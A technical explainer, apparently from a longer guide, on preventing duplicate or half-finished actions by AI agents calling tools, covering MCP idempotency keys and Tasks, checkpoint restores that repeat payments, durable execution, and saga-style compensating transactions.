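The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published two months before the July revision, notes that MCP doesn't itself enforce idempotency and leaves it to the underlying message standards. According to the agency, this leaves client developers responsible, and they may handle it badly or overlook it. The July revision still didn't add an idempotency key. Better client software can't solve the problem alone, because a client can create a key and resend it, but only the server can prevent a repeated call from taking effect twice.

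### What the Tasks extension solves

The proposal that removed resumable streams points developers to tasks instead. A task is a job that the server runs in the background while the client checks on it. Tasks began as an experimental part of MCP in November 2025 and became an optional extension in July 2026. Chang and McCaffrey (2026), in *Tasks Extension*, describe the current version, which works as follows for a two-hour data analysis:

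1. The client calls the tool and states in the request that it supports tasks.
2. The server decides to run the job as a task. It saves a record of the task and only then returns a task identifier.
3. The client stores the identifier on disk, so that it can continue after a crash, and asks for the task's status at intervals with `tasks/get`.
4. When the job is finished, `tasks/get` returns the result that the tool would otherwise have returned directly.

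A `tasks/get` request only reads, so the client can repeat it freely. If the connection breaks during the analysis, the client can still get the result. To stop the job, the client sends `tasks/cancel`. The server must acknowledge this request but doesn't have to stop the job, which may still finish normally.

Tasks shorten the time in which a broken connection can do harm. Suppose connections fail at random, on average once every ten hours. A client that waits two hours for a direct reply has about an 18% chance of losing it. If the server instead returns a task identifier within one second, the chance of losing the identifier is about 1 in 36,000.

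But if this reply gets lost, the client has much the same problem as before. For example, a tool called `pay_salaries` might take 20 minutes to pay 300 employees. The server creates a task and starts paying, but the reply with the identifier never arrives. Without the identifier, the client can't check on the task or cancel it. It can't ask for a list of tasks either, because the maintainers removed that request. The payments may continue after the connection drops, since cancelling a task requires a separate request that includes its identifier. If the client calls `pay_salaries` again, the server may create a second task and pay everyone twice.

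*Tasks* (SEP-1686), the original proposal by Bansal and Chang (2025), had the client create the task's identifier. After a lost reply, the client would send the call again with the same identifier, and the server would return an error because the task already existed. The client could then ask for the task's status. Bansal and Chang warned that if servers created the identifiers, a client that lost the reply would have no safe way to retry. They acknowledged that their design would require servers built on existing job systems to store a table matching the client's identifiers to their own. The Model Context Protocol specification published in November 2025 nevertheless had the server create the identifier, and the extension still does.

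The original design also protected less against repeated actions than its rationale suggested. Under its rules, a server "MAY" check whether an identifier was already in use, so a compliant server could still run a job twice. A server that didn't support tasks had to ignore the identifier and run the call normally, so a retry would have repeated the action there too.

The extension does protect a user's answers against repetition. If a task needs an answer from the user, the server gives its question a label that must remain unique for the life of the task, and it should ignore a second answer to the same question. The call that creates the task has no such label. An idempotency key on that call would let the server recognise a retry and return the existing task's identifier.

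Clients can't choose this protection. They can indicate that they support tasks, but the server decides for each call whether to create one. A payment that takes two seconds will probably get an ordinary reply instead of a task.

### Where keys stand in MCP

During the work on SEP-1686 in November 2025, MCP's maintainers deferred idempotency keys to a later proposal and assigned the subject to the group responsible for transports. A contributor to MCP's software kits reported this in a comment on *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026), a demonstration of how keys could work, written for discussions in MCP's financial services group.

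The demonstration added an `idempotencyKey` field to tool calls. According to its guide, *MCP Idempotency Demo*, the client created a random key for every call. By default the client did not retry after a timeout, but developers could set a number of retries, all of which would use the same key.

The contributor closed the demonstration on 24 March 2026, the day it appeared, because a software kit can't add a field that the specification doesn't define, and nobody had yet filed the promised proposal. The contributor invited MarlzRana to submit one.

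As of late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol project's official index listed no proposals about idempotency keys. Someone may still be drafting one, since every proposal listed there was accepted or final. Under the project's *SEP guidelines*, a proposal remains a draft on GitHub until a working group or the core maintainers agree to sponsor it.

A standard field would let a host retry calls to any server that supported it. At present each developer can choose a different name and place for the key, so a host needs special code for each tool. But if a client attached a key to every call, as in the demonstration, a server that ignored the field would still act twice on a retry, and the host could wrongly assume the retry was safe. A future proposal would therefore need a reliable way for servers to declare which tools honour keys. It should probably also set rules for how long keys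 last and what happens when a repeat arrives while the first call is still running.

### How online shops require keys over MCP

Developers can add keys without waiting for the protocol by putting them in a tool's arguments. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for purchases by software agents, does this for shops that offer their checkout through MCP. UCP's *Checkout Capability*, in the version dated 8 April 2026, requires a key for two of its five tools:

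| Tool | Key required? | Likely effect of a repeat without a key |
|---|---|---|
| `create_checkout` | no | a second unfinished checkout, which places no order |
| `get_checkout` | no | none, because it only reads |
| `update_checkout` | no | usually none, because the call states the new contents |
| `complete_checkout` | yes | a second order or charge, unless the shop notices that the checkout is complete |
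| `cancel_checkout` | yes | probably an error, because the checkout is already cancelled |

This is a sensible place to draw the line. The two required keys protect the steps that settle a purchase, and a lost reply from `create_checkout` costs little. A call to place an order has this form, with the payment details left out:

```json
{"name": "complete_checkout",
 "arguments": {
   "meta": {
     "ucp-agent": {"profile": "..."},
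     "idempotency-key": "1b7e02c4-63d9-4f0a-9c55-2ad81f6e7b30"},
   "id": "checkout_58f1",
   "checkout": {"payment": {}}}}
```

A shopping platform that signs its requests cryptographically also puts the idempotency key in a header that the signature covers. The key then helps against attackers as well as lost replies. An attacker who resends a copied order can't change the key without invalidating the signature, so the shop can recognise the copy.

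In MCP, the model normally writes a call's arguments, so it can make mistakes with the key if the key is one of them. It might create a new key for each attempt, which could lead to a double order. It might also copy a key from an earlier purchase, in which case the shop would reject the new order or, if it didn't compare arguments, return the old order's result. The host can avoid both mistakes by filling in the key itself after the model has chosen the call, but it has to know which argument is the key. For UCP's tools, a developer can write one rule that identifies the key and use it with every shop that follows the standard.

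## What goes wrong when an agent is restarted and acts again?

An idempotency key works only if the retry carries the same key as the first attempt. Ordinary software can do this easily because the program that hit the timeout still has the key and arguments in memory and resends both unchanged. An agent may instead decide again what to do, so its next request can have a different key, amount, wording or recipient. This is most likely after a crash, when the host restarts the agent from a copy saved before the action.

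### Why the next request differs

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number, which the bank uses to detect duplicates, and the bank pays Bob. Then the agent crashes, and the host restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent has no memory of the payment, so it requests the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank finds no match and pays Bob again, for a total of $1,000.

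Turning off the randomness in how a model picks its words doesn't reliably prevent this, because tiny rounding differences in the chips that run the model can still change its output from one run to the next.

Agents also repeat actions without being restored. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, and left the outcome of each uncertain. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. A repeated proposal does harm only if the original action took effect and nothing stops the repeat.

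### Three sources for the key

The key can come from the model, the call's arguments or the call's place in the run. The table applies to a server that checks keys and rejects a key reused with different arguments.

| Source of the key | Identical retry | Reworded retry | Two identical purchases, both wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes it | one purchase if the model repeats its key, otherwise two | an error if the model repeats its key, otherwise two purchases | two purchases, if the model writes two keys |
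| The host computes a hash of the arguments | one purchase | two purchases | one purchase, because the keys match |
| The host uses the step's position in the run | one purchase | an error, but no second purchase | two purchases, if the host counts two steps |

Models handle idempotency keys fairly well as long as nothing interrupts them. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on simulated services that lost replies, delayed requests or delivered requests twice. When every tool that changed something accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of the runs with faults, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the runs where a timed-out request was still in progress, 432 retries reused the original key and none caused a duplicate. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt that had no key, and 68% of those caused duplicates. In two cases the agent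 changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both produced duplicates.

Li therefore recommends that the host assign one key to each intended action and overwrite any different key the model supplies on a retry. The agents in these tests still had their earlier calls in the conversation, whereas an agent restored to a point before it wrote the key has no earlier key to copy.

A hash, a short code calculated from data, avoids this problem because the same data always gives the same code, so the host can compute it again. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* advises developers to hash the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the body of the request. It warns against using random identifiers or timestamps created at retry time, since they give the retry a new key.

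Pan objects in *Agent Idempotency Is an Orchestration Contract, Not a Tool Property* that hashing a tool call's arguments fails as soon as the model rewords its plan. The model may round the amount differently, write the currency in lower case or change a word in the payment note. Each of these changes produces a new hash and possibly a second charge.

Pan's post is a personal blog with no measurements, but Xu and colleagues provide some. They collected 324 pairs of calls that had the same effect but differed in form. Using rules for each tool to put the arguments into a standard form reduced the share of these pairs that went undetected from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules also treated the calls as distinct in all 324 pairs with different effects. AWS's advice is therefore workable for agents if developers write such rules for each tool, which takes more work than hashing the unmodified request.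 However, these rules cannot distinguish a retry from a deliberate purchase of a second gift card.

Other designs change what goes into the hash. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) includes the agent's identity and a time period. If each period lasted an hour, two identical gift cards bought at 10:05 and 10:10 would share a key, while a payment sent at 10:59 and retried at 11:01 would get two keys. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) hashes only the fields that a tool's developer selects, and the tool returns its earlier result for any match within 24 hours by default. A developer could include the order number and leave out the payment note, so that rewording the note would not change the hash.

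Pan would build the key from the run, the logical step, the tool and the object of the action, such as an order number. The host passes the key to the tool without involving the model. If the step comes up again, the host follows that tool's policy and returns the earlier result, refuses the call, or runs it again at a person's request.

Deciding what counts as the same step is difficult. In a conventional program, a step corresponds to a place in the code, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. A restarted agent may book the hotel before the flight, making its third call a different action from the one before the restart. Pan requires that two plans to "charge the customer" count as one step, but gives no general method for recognising when plans match.

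Xu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by tying the key to the user's approval. Their system, CapLease, works as follows:

1. The user confirms a specific action, and the system saves the action, the confirmation and the number of times the action may run.
2. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, the system finds the existing record and grants nothing new.
3. Before the call, the system marks one permitted run as started and derives the idempotency key from the record.
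4. After a crash, it retries with that key until the service confirms the result.

A user who wants two gift cards approves two purchases. The team killed and restarted processes in 12,000 test schedules and found no duplicate effects when the outside service honoured the key. Duplicates occurred when the service ignored it. An ordinary server database with the same records worked equally well, so the protection comes from keeping a lasting record of each approval, not from a special kind of token.

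### A checkpoint rewinds only the agent

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state that the host can use to restart the agent. Developers use checkpoints to recover from crashes, to pause for a person's approval and to try a different approach from an earlier point. Restoring a checkpoint erases the agent's memory of everything that happened after it was saved, but doesn't undo any payments the agent made or emails it sent in that time.

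Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint paid twice, and none of ten runs without a restore did. This small test used one model and a bank that relied on reference numbers written by that model. It shows that restoring can cause duplicates very reliably in such a design, but not how often this happens elsewhere. The team also found user reports of repeated actions or similar trouble with side effects for all 12 agent frameworks it surveyed. (A framework is a software kit for building agents.)

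A restored agent may also still have a single-use approval that it has already used. If the service checks only that the approval is genuine, it will accept the approval again, as it did in both of the team's attempts. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

Some systems save results so that the agent doesn't have to repeat earlier work. When a user rewinds an agent in *AgentRewind* (2026), the system reuses the logged model replies and tool results from before the checkpoint. It restores the files to their state at the checkpoint, then asks the model for one new reply. The reused results don't include a payment made after the checkpoint, so something else has to stop the agent from repeating it.

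### How ACRFence would check a restored agent's calls

ACRFence is a design for a program that sits between the agent and its tool servers. It would handle a restored agent's calls in these steps:

1. During normal work, it logs every irreversible call with the tool, the arguments and the branch of the run.
2. After a restore, a separate language model compares each new call with the logged one. It disregards fields that normally change between runs, such as reference numbers and times, and compares those that express intent, such as the amount and the recipient.
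3. If the calls mean the same, ACRFence returns the logged result without contacting the bank.
4. If they differ, for example because the $500 would now go to Carol, it blocks the call and shows the earlier entry. To go ahead, the agent needs an explicit fork, which marks the call as part of a new branch of work.
5. If a call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent before it makes the call.

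The design handles rewording directly and doesn't require developers to write rules for each tool. But Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested it, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be deceived. If the model matched a second gift card with the log entry for the first, it would block a purchase that the user wanted. A fork also leaves the original payment in place, so if the agent forks and pays Carol, Bob still has his $500 unless someone recovers it.

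### Rules for resuming correctly

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, sets out six properties that a framework should have when it continues an interrupted run. The examples apply them to the trip with a flight, a hotel and a car:

| Property | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | the run continues from its last saved state | the agent begins again with an empty itinerary |
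| Effect exactly-once | a completed action does not run again | the agent books a second flight |
| Fork determinism | a new answer to an old question gets its own outcome | the traveller changes "yes" to "no", but the hotel booking goes ahead |
| Checkpoint validity | the framework refuses to save malformed data | it saves an itinerary without a date, and a later step fails |
| Consume-once | one approval counts once | two processes each book a car after a single "yes" |
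| Recovery determinism | identical saved records lead to identical decisions | one restart skips the hotel and another books it again |

Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. If a framework receives "yes" twice for the same question, the second may be an accidental duplicate, which it should ignore, or a request to start a new branch, which it should carry out. Khan proves that no framework can handle both cases correctly unless the message contains something to tell them apart.

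Khan then tested the versions of five frameworks that were current in July 2026. Most tests used simple programs in place of a language model, so that random differences in a model's output couldn't affect the results. Khan interrupted or killed each program, resumed it, and kept a count of its actions outside the framework's saved state.

| Framework | Main result |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | repeated completed work after a crash, but not after a pause for approval; ignored a changed answer; saved invalid data without warning |
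| LlamaIndex Workflows | repeated the earlier part of a step in one of two methods, as its documentation warns |
| CrewAI | repeated completed steps |
| pydantic-graph | could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step, so nothing was repeated and nothing finished |
| AutoGen AgentChat | passed the tests that applied to it |

According to CrewAI's documentation, restoring a checkpoint would resume "without re-running completed work". In the test, a completed step ran again, but the total in the framework's saved state was the same as if the step had run once. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice, and someone checking only the agent's state would have found no sign of the second charge.

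LangGraph can store checkpoints in memory, SQLite or PostgreSQL. Khan got the same results with all three when requests arrived one after another, and traced the faults to LangGraph's main loop, so switching databases doesn't fix them. The changed-answer fault also appeared in all 80 runs with two Claude models.

In another failure, the approved action ran twice when two processes answered the same approval request at once. This happened in all ten trials on each database. With 16 processes, the action ran 16 times in every trial. LangGraph doesn't record the approval as used until the approved step finishes, so a step that waits for a slow model reply leaves more time for another process to use the same approval.

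Khan also built a repair for LangGraph, called REMIT, which sits between the framework and its database. It rejects invalid data before LangGraph saves it and gives a changed answer its own outcome. By default, it doesn't prevent two processes from using the same approval at once. An early attempt to fix this required each process to claim the approval when LangGraph saved the answer, but the process that lost the claim received its error only after it had acted. A later version requires the claim when LangGraph reads the checkpoint, before the approved step begins. With this version, only one process acted in each of ten trials on both databases, and also when the two processes ran on different machines.

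This protection is optional because LangGraph uses the same operation to inspect a paused run and to resume it. If the protection were always on, a program that only inspected the run would use up the approval unless its developer added a special setting. REMIT's basic layer added at most 5% to LangGraph's running time. Khan's reported repairs do not cover LangGraph's most costly fault for a payment agent, which is that it repeats completed work after a crash.

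### How often restored agents are in an inconsistent state

Khan's tests show which faults exist but not how often they matter in realistic tasks. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint in each run and looked for five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits part of the agent's own state | the conversation returns, but the files do not | 67.2% |
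| The restored parts come from different moments | the agent remembers passing a test, but has the files from before the fix | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | the agent's mailing list includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
| The repeated work turns out differently | a random check misses a fault that it caught before | 67.7% |
| The agent has no record of an outside action | the agent creates a second access key and loses track of the first | 2.3% |

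Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could change a task's outcome as relevant, so the high figures don't mean that two-thirds of restored agents do damage. The low figure for unrecorded actions is also a poor guide to payment agents, because most tasks involved local files, databases or a simulated household. However, the researchers showed that an attacker could exploit such failures, for example to obtain a second payment under one approval.

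Saving more of the agent's state helped with some failures. E2B, which saves the files and memory of a complete virtual machine, had no cases of missing or mismatched internal state, but it could not restore anything outside that machine. The researchers also recommend that agents record exact values. If an agent writes "now" in a saved note instead of a date and time, the note's meaning changes when the agent resumes.

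Developers can't eliminate repeated or skipped actions just by choosing whether an agent saves its progress before or after it acts. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between the action and the save. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when it saved first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. These rates don't predict how often agents fail in practice, because the researchers placed every failure at the worst moment.

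### What durable execution adds

Durable-execution systems, such as Temporal and DBOS, save the result of every step so that a program can continue after a crash. In Temporal, the developer separates the workflow, which determines the order of the steps, from the activities, which call models, tools and other services. If the machine crashes after the flight booking, recovery goes like this:

1. Another machine runs the workflow code again from the beginning.
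2. At each completed activity, Temporal supplies the saved result and doesn't repeat the call.
3. The model's earlier replies also come from the saved history, so the agent doesn't make those decisions again, as Temporal (2025) explains.
4. An activity that was running during the crash starts again from scratch.

Recording the model's decision to book the flight in the workflow history largely restores the assumption behind ordinary retries, because the retry has the same arguments and the same place in the run. Temporal's *Activity Definition* suggests combining the identifiers of the workflow run and the activity to form an idempotency key. AWS, in its guide to durable workflows, tells developers to create the key once, inside a recorded step, and pass it to every attempt, because a key created outside such a step changes when the workflow runs again.

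Khan ran the same kind of test on DBOS, killing the program after it had saved its first step. The completed action did not repeat, a changed answer got its own outcome, and a duplicate answer had no effect. Resuming after a person answered took 2.9 to 5 times as long as with LangGraph's checkpoints, but that matters little if the person took an hour to reply.

The step that was running during the crash still depends on the outside service to recognise the repeated key. If the airline charged the card but Temporal had not yet saved the result, Temporal calls the airline again. Temporal therefore guarantees that an activity runs "at least once" (Temporal, *What is idempotency?*). *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that services should also confirm when an effect is final, not just that they have accepted a request.

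Durable execution doesn't prevent duplicate actions when the model repeats a request. Suppose the airline never replies, Temporal stops retrying after several attempts, and the model receives an error. If the model then requests the flight again, Temporal treats the request as a new activity with a new identifier. An idempotency key built from that identifier is also new, so the airline may sell a second ticket. To prevent this, the host must either use a key tied to the user's approval or the order, or check for an existing booking first.

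## How does a saga undo a task of several steps?

Idempotency keys and saved results protect single calls, but they don't undo completed steps when a later one fails. The traveller's $400 flight and $300 hotel room were each booked exactly once, but the car booking failed, so both now have to be cancelled. A single database would undo the earlier steps automatically. When four companies run the servers, the usual method is a saga, in which a coordinating program runs the offsetting actions if the task can't be finished.

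### What a database transaction guarantees

To commit a transaction is to make its changes final, and to abort it is to discard them. Databases traditionally guarantee four properties, known by the acronym ACID, which comes from Haerder and Reuter, in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (1983). The definitions here follow Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, and the examples assume that one database holds the whole trip:

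| Property | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | all the changes happen, or none | if the car booking fails, the flight and hotel bookings disappear too |
| Consistency | the data moves from one valid state to another | the airline never sells more seats than the plane has |
| Isolation | simultaneous transactions give the same result as transactions run one after another | no other customer acts on a half-booked trip |
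| Durability | committed changes survive failures | a confirmed booking survives a power cut |

To provide atomicity and isolation, a database usually locks the records that a transaction touches until it commits, and keeps their old values in case the transaction aborts. Locks do little harm if they last a few milliseconds. But an agent may spend minutes comparing hotels or wait overnight for a person's approval, and a lock on the flight's record would stop everyone else from booking that flight in the meantime.

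Large transactions also cause more deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for a record the other has locked. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) cites an analysis in which the frequency of deadlock grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size. A transaction that touches twice as many records would deadlock 16 times as often.

### Why four companies rarely share one transaction

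Separate databases can share a transaction through two-phase commit. Codemia's *Two-Phase Commit Walkthrough* (2025) describes the steps, which for the trip would be:

1. A coordinator asks the airline, the hotel and the car company whether each can commit its booking.
2. Each company checks the request, locks the records it needs, saves its intention to disk and votes yes or no.
3. If all three vote yes, the coordinator tells them to commit. Otherwise it tells them to abort.

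A company that has voted yes must honour its vote, even after a crash, so it keeps the seat or room locked until it learns the outcome. If the coordinator fails after the vote, the lock may last until someone fixes the failure, and few airlines would let a stranger's agent lock their seats with no time limit.

Every participant also has to support two-phase commit. According to Particular Software, a maker of messaging tools for developers, managed cloud services don't support the version built into Windows. Ordinary web interfaces and mail servers don't offer two-phase commit either (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., *Atomix*, 2026). Pat Helland, who promoted distributed transactions for much of his career, reported in *Life beyond Distributed Transactions* (2007) that developers of large systems generally don't rely on them.

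### The saga and its guarantee

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, T1 to Tn. Each commits by itself and releases its locks at once. Each also has a compensating transaction, C1 for T1 and so on, which undoes its effects "from a semantic point of view". The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

```text
T1, T2, ..., Tn                          everything succeeds
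T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1         the first j steps succeed, then

the saga undoes them (0 ≤ j < n)
```

In the trip, T1 books the flight, T2 the hotel and T3 the car, and T4 sends the confirmation email. If the car booking fails, the sequence is T1, T2, C2, C1. T3 needs no compensation because it changed nothing, and the email is never sent.

T4 needs no compensation either, because no later step can fail. *Managing data consistency in a microservice architecture using Sagas* (2019) applies the same reasoning to earlier steps. In its example, a shop creates an order, reserves the customer's credit and approves the order. The shop needs a compensation for creating the order, because the customer may lack credit, but not for reserving the credit, because the approval that follows cannot fail.

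A compensation should reverse the saga's own change rather than restore the old data. Suppose a flight has 95 booked seats and the saga books one more, making 96. Another customer then books two, making 98. Restoring the old value of 95 would erase that customer's booking, so the compensation should subtract one, leaving 97.

The coordinator logs each saga command before acting on it. When a step finishes, it also logs the matching compensation and its arguments. For the flight, these could be a tool called `cancel_flight` and the airline's booking reference. After a crash, the coordinator searches the log for sagas with a start but no end and compensates their completed steps, last one first.

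This arrangement can suit agents, even though an agent decides the order of its steps while it runs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer therefore can't write recovery code for every possible path. But Garcia-Molina and Salem's program registered each compensation as the step finished, so nobody had to know the whole sequence in advance. A host could do the same after every tool call, if it knew which tool undoes the one it just called.

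The compensation code must also remain available. A conventional database can restore old values from its log without the program that changed them, but a saga has to run its compensation code. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested storing that code in the database. An agent's host can't store the code for `cancel_flight`, because it runs on the airline's server, and the airline may change or withdraw the tool before the agent needs it.

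Microsoft describes two ways to coordinate a saga. In orchestration, a central program directs every step, while in choreography, each service reacts to events the others publish. MCP's design favours orchestration, because its servers can't see each other and keep no session. The host, or a program beside it, is the natural place for the log, since all four calls pass through it.

Undoing steps in reverse order matters when one step depends on another. If the agent booked an airport transfer under the flight's reference number, it should cancel the transfer before the flight, while the reference is still valid. It can cancel independent bookings in any order or at the same time, according to Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*. Some recent agent designs, including *Janus* (2026), therefore use the dependencies between steps to decide the undo order. *Verified Detection and Prevention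 of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) instead has the system finish each call before it starts the next, so the order to reverse is clear.

### Going back or going forward

Cancelling completed steps is backward recovery. Forward recovery means finishing the missing steps. Garcia-Molina and Salem also combine the two by means of save-points, saved copies of the program's state. If a saga has a save-point after T2 and crashes during T4, recovery goes like this:

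1. The database discards the unfinished T4.
2. The coordinator runs C3 to undo T3.
3. The program restarts from the save-point and runs T3 and T4 again.

An agent restored from an ordinary checkpoint skips the second of these actions. The agent in Zheng and colleagues' example skipped it and paid Bob twice.

Pure forward recovery requires no compensations, but it works only if every step will eventually succeed when the coordinator keeps retrying it. A bank can add interest to its accounts this way, but retrying won't complete the trip if it depends on one car company that has no cars left.

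The agent could try another company, though. If the other car costs $30 more and cancelling the flight costs $50, booking the other car is cheaper, and the traveller still gets the trip. In a similar example from Microsoft, a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Offering another hotel is better than cancelling the flights, and Microsoft leaves the choice to the customer.

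A saga may also reach a point after which it can only go forward. Microsoft sorts steps into three kinds by their relation to that point:

- **Compensable** steps come before it, and the coordinator can still offset them.
- The **pivot** is the point of no return. Once it succeeds, the saga has to finish.
- **Retryable** steps come after it. They must be safe to repeat, so that the coordinator can keep trying until they succeed.

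If the airline gives no refunds, buying the ticket should be the pivot. The agent would first book the hotel and the car, if both allow free cancellation, then buy the ticket, and finally send the email. If no car were available, it would cancel the hotel and never buy the ticket. arc42's *saga pattern*, a page from a guide to software quality, lists sending an email or payout before the pivot as a common mistake, because neither can be retracted if a later step fails.

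### The rollback in dollars

Now suppose that the agent booked the flight first, that the hotel gives full refunds and that the airline keeps a $50 fee. A traveller who starts with $1,000 sees these changes:

| Action | Payment or refund | Balance | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | $1,000 | none |
| T1: book the flight | −$400 | $600 | flight |
| T2: book the hotel | −$300 | $300 | flight, hotel |
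| T3: book the car | none, because the booking fails | $300 | flight, hotel |
| C2: cancel the hotel | +$300 | $600 | flight |
| C1: cancel the flight | +$350 | $950 | none |

The saga's guarantee has held, but the traveller has lost $50 and has four new entries on the bank statement. If the refunds take ten days to arrive, the traveller has only $300 to spend until then. An aborted database transaction would have left the traveller with the full $1,000 and no new entries.

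Compensations have to be safe to repeat, because the coordinator must retry `cancel_flight` if the reply is lost, or it might leave the saga half undone. If the airline's server issued a refund for each of two attempts, the traveller would receive $700 for a $400 ticket. The cancellation therefore needs an idempotency key, just as the booking did.

arc42 warns that a step may succeed after the coordinator has given up on it, so that a charge arrives after its refund. Suppose the car company takes too long to answer. The coordinator assumes the booking failed and sends `cancel_car`, but there is no booking to cancel yet. The delayed booking then goes through, and the traveller still has a car booked for a cancelled trip.

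Bogard's *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions*, a guide to applying Helland's ideas, requires compensations to be commutative, meaning that the order of arrival doesn't affect the result. If the cancellation arrived before the booking, the car company's server would therefore have to remember the cancellation and refuse the booking. The cancellation would also need a label that the host chose beforehand, since there would be no booking reference yet.

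### What happens when a compensation fails

Each cancellation is another call that can fail, and the risk grows with the length of the task. If each compensation succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that ten all succeed is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 82%. Of 1,000 ten-step tasks that need a complete rollback, about 183 would be left partly undone. One retry would cut this to about four, if the retry also had a 98% chance of success:

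| Compensations needed | All succeed without retries | All succeed with one retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 67% | 99.2% |

These figures overstate how much retries help. A retry helps if the network dropped a message, but not if the hotel's free-cancellation period has ended. If half of the failures were permanent, ten compensations would all succeed only about 90% of the time, however often the coordinator tried again. Failures may also share a cause, such as an outage at the company that handles refunds for both the airline and the hotel.

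Garcia-Molina and Salem offer two remedies for a compensation that keeps failing. A developer can supply an alternative version that reaches the same result by another method, or a person can correct the fault and let the saga continue. They concede that manual repair is inelegant but consider it practical, because a waiting saga holds no locks and doesn't delay other work. Microsoft recommends that the coordinator save its progress during the rollback, so that it can resume where it stopped, and alert staff to the reason for the failure.

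### What others see before the saga ends

A saga runs without isolation. Each step commits as soon as it finishes, so other people and programs can see its result while the rest of the task may still fail. Suppose an agent books a hotel's last room for $300. A second traveller finds the hotel full and pays $380 elsewhere. Ten minutes later the agent's car booking fails and it cancels the room. The agent's rollback is complete, but the second traveller has spent $80 more than necessary. Garcia-Molina and Salem state that the system makes no effort to notify or abort transactions that may have seen a result before it was cancelled.

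Microsoft lists three kinds of error that can follow. In a lost update, one saga overwrites another's change. In a dirty read, a saga relies on data that another saga hasn't finished changing, like the "full" hotel. In a fuzzy read, two steps of the same saga see different values because something changed in between. Developers can reduce these errors in several ways:

| Countermeasure | How it works | Example |
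|---|---|---|
| Semantic lock | mark a record as provisional | the hotel lists the room as "pending" until the trip is complete |
| Commutative updates | use changes that give the same result in any order | add or subtract seats instead of writing a new total |
| Pessimistic view | move changes that others might rely on to the end | the airline adds loyalty points only after the pivot |
| Reread values | check that data hasn't changed before writing | the agent checks the price again before paying |
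| Version file | log the operations on a record and apply them in the right order | a cancellation that arrives early still cancels its booking |
| Choice by risk | use stronger protection where more is at stake | a locked transaction for a $20,000 transfer, a saga for a $20 ticket |

An agent's host can reorder steps or reread a price on its own, but most of the other measures require changes to the servers. For example, a hotel can't show a room as pending if its database has no such status.

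Intermediate results can also go missing. In an example from Garcia-Molina and Salem, a program withdraws money from one account and, two steps later, deposits it in another. Until the deposit, the amount exists only in the program's memory, so an audit would find money missing. They recommend recording the sum in the database as "in transit". An agent could cause the same problem if the only record of a half-finished transfer was in its conversation.

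Mohammadi and colleagues measured how often agents interfere with each other. In a simulated shop, several agents worked on the same orders at once, some trying to cancel an order and others trying to change its address. Each agent read the order, called the GPT-4o-mini model and then wrote its change. Without isolation, there were three conflicts per run with four agents and seven with eight. Locking the order during each call made no difference, because the agents released the lock while the model was choosing the next step.

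Locking the order for the whole task prevented the conflicts but made agents wait for one another. Checking for changes just before writing also prevented the conflicts but rejected three or seven changes per run. The researchers forced the agents to overlap, so the results show which protections work but not how often real agents collide.

### When is a compensation correct?

If other people have already acted on a step, it isn't obvious what undoing it should achieve. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give a strict definition. Let T be the transaction to undo, CT its compensation, and dep(T) the transactions that read data T had changed. The compensation is "sound" if the database ends in the same state as if only dep(T) had run:

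```text
state after T, dep(T) and CT  =  state after dep(T) alone
```

Simple additions and subtractions can meet this standard. If a bank credits an account with $200 by mistake, the customer deposits $50, and the bank then takes back the $200, the balance is $50 higher than at the start, as it would have been without the mistake. But if the bank approved a loan because of the higher balance, taking back the $200 doesn't reverse the loan.

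Korth and colleagues give the example of a 100-seat flight with 95 seats booked and ten requests already refused. Transaction T books the last five seats. The airline refuses a request for three seats because the flight is full, and then T's customer cancels.

| | Booked seats | Refused requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before T | 95 | 10 |
| After T, the refused request and the cancellation | 95 | 11 |
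| If T had never happened | 98 | 10 |

Three people would have had seats if T had never run, so the compensation isn't sound. Korth and colleagues still consider it acceptable. They define weaker kinds of soundness, which require only that certain conditions hold after the compensation if they would have held without T. Here the condition is that the airline never books more than 100 seats.

They also set three rules for every compensation:

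- If no other transaction has come between T and its compensation, the result must be a plain undo.
- Other transactions must see the data either before or after the compensation, never halfway through it.
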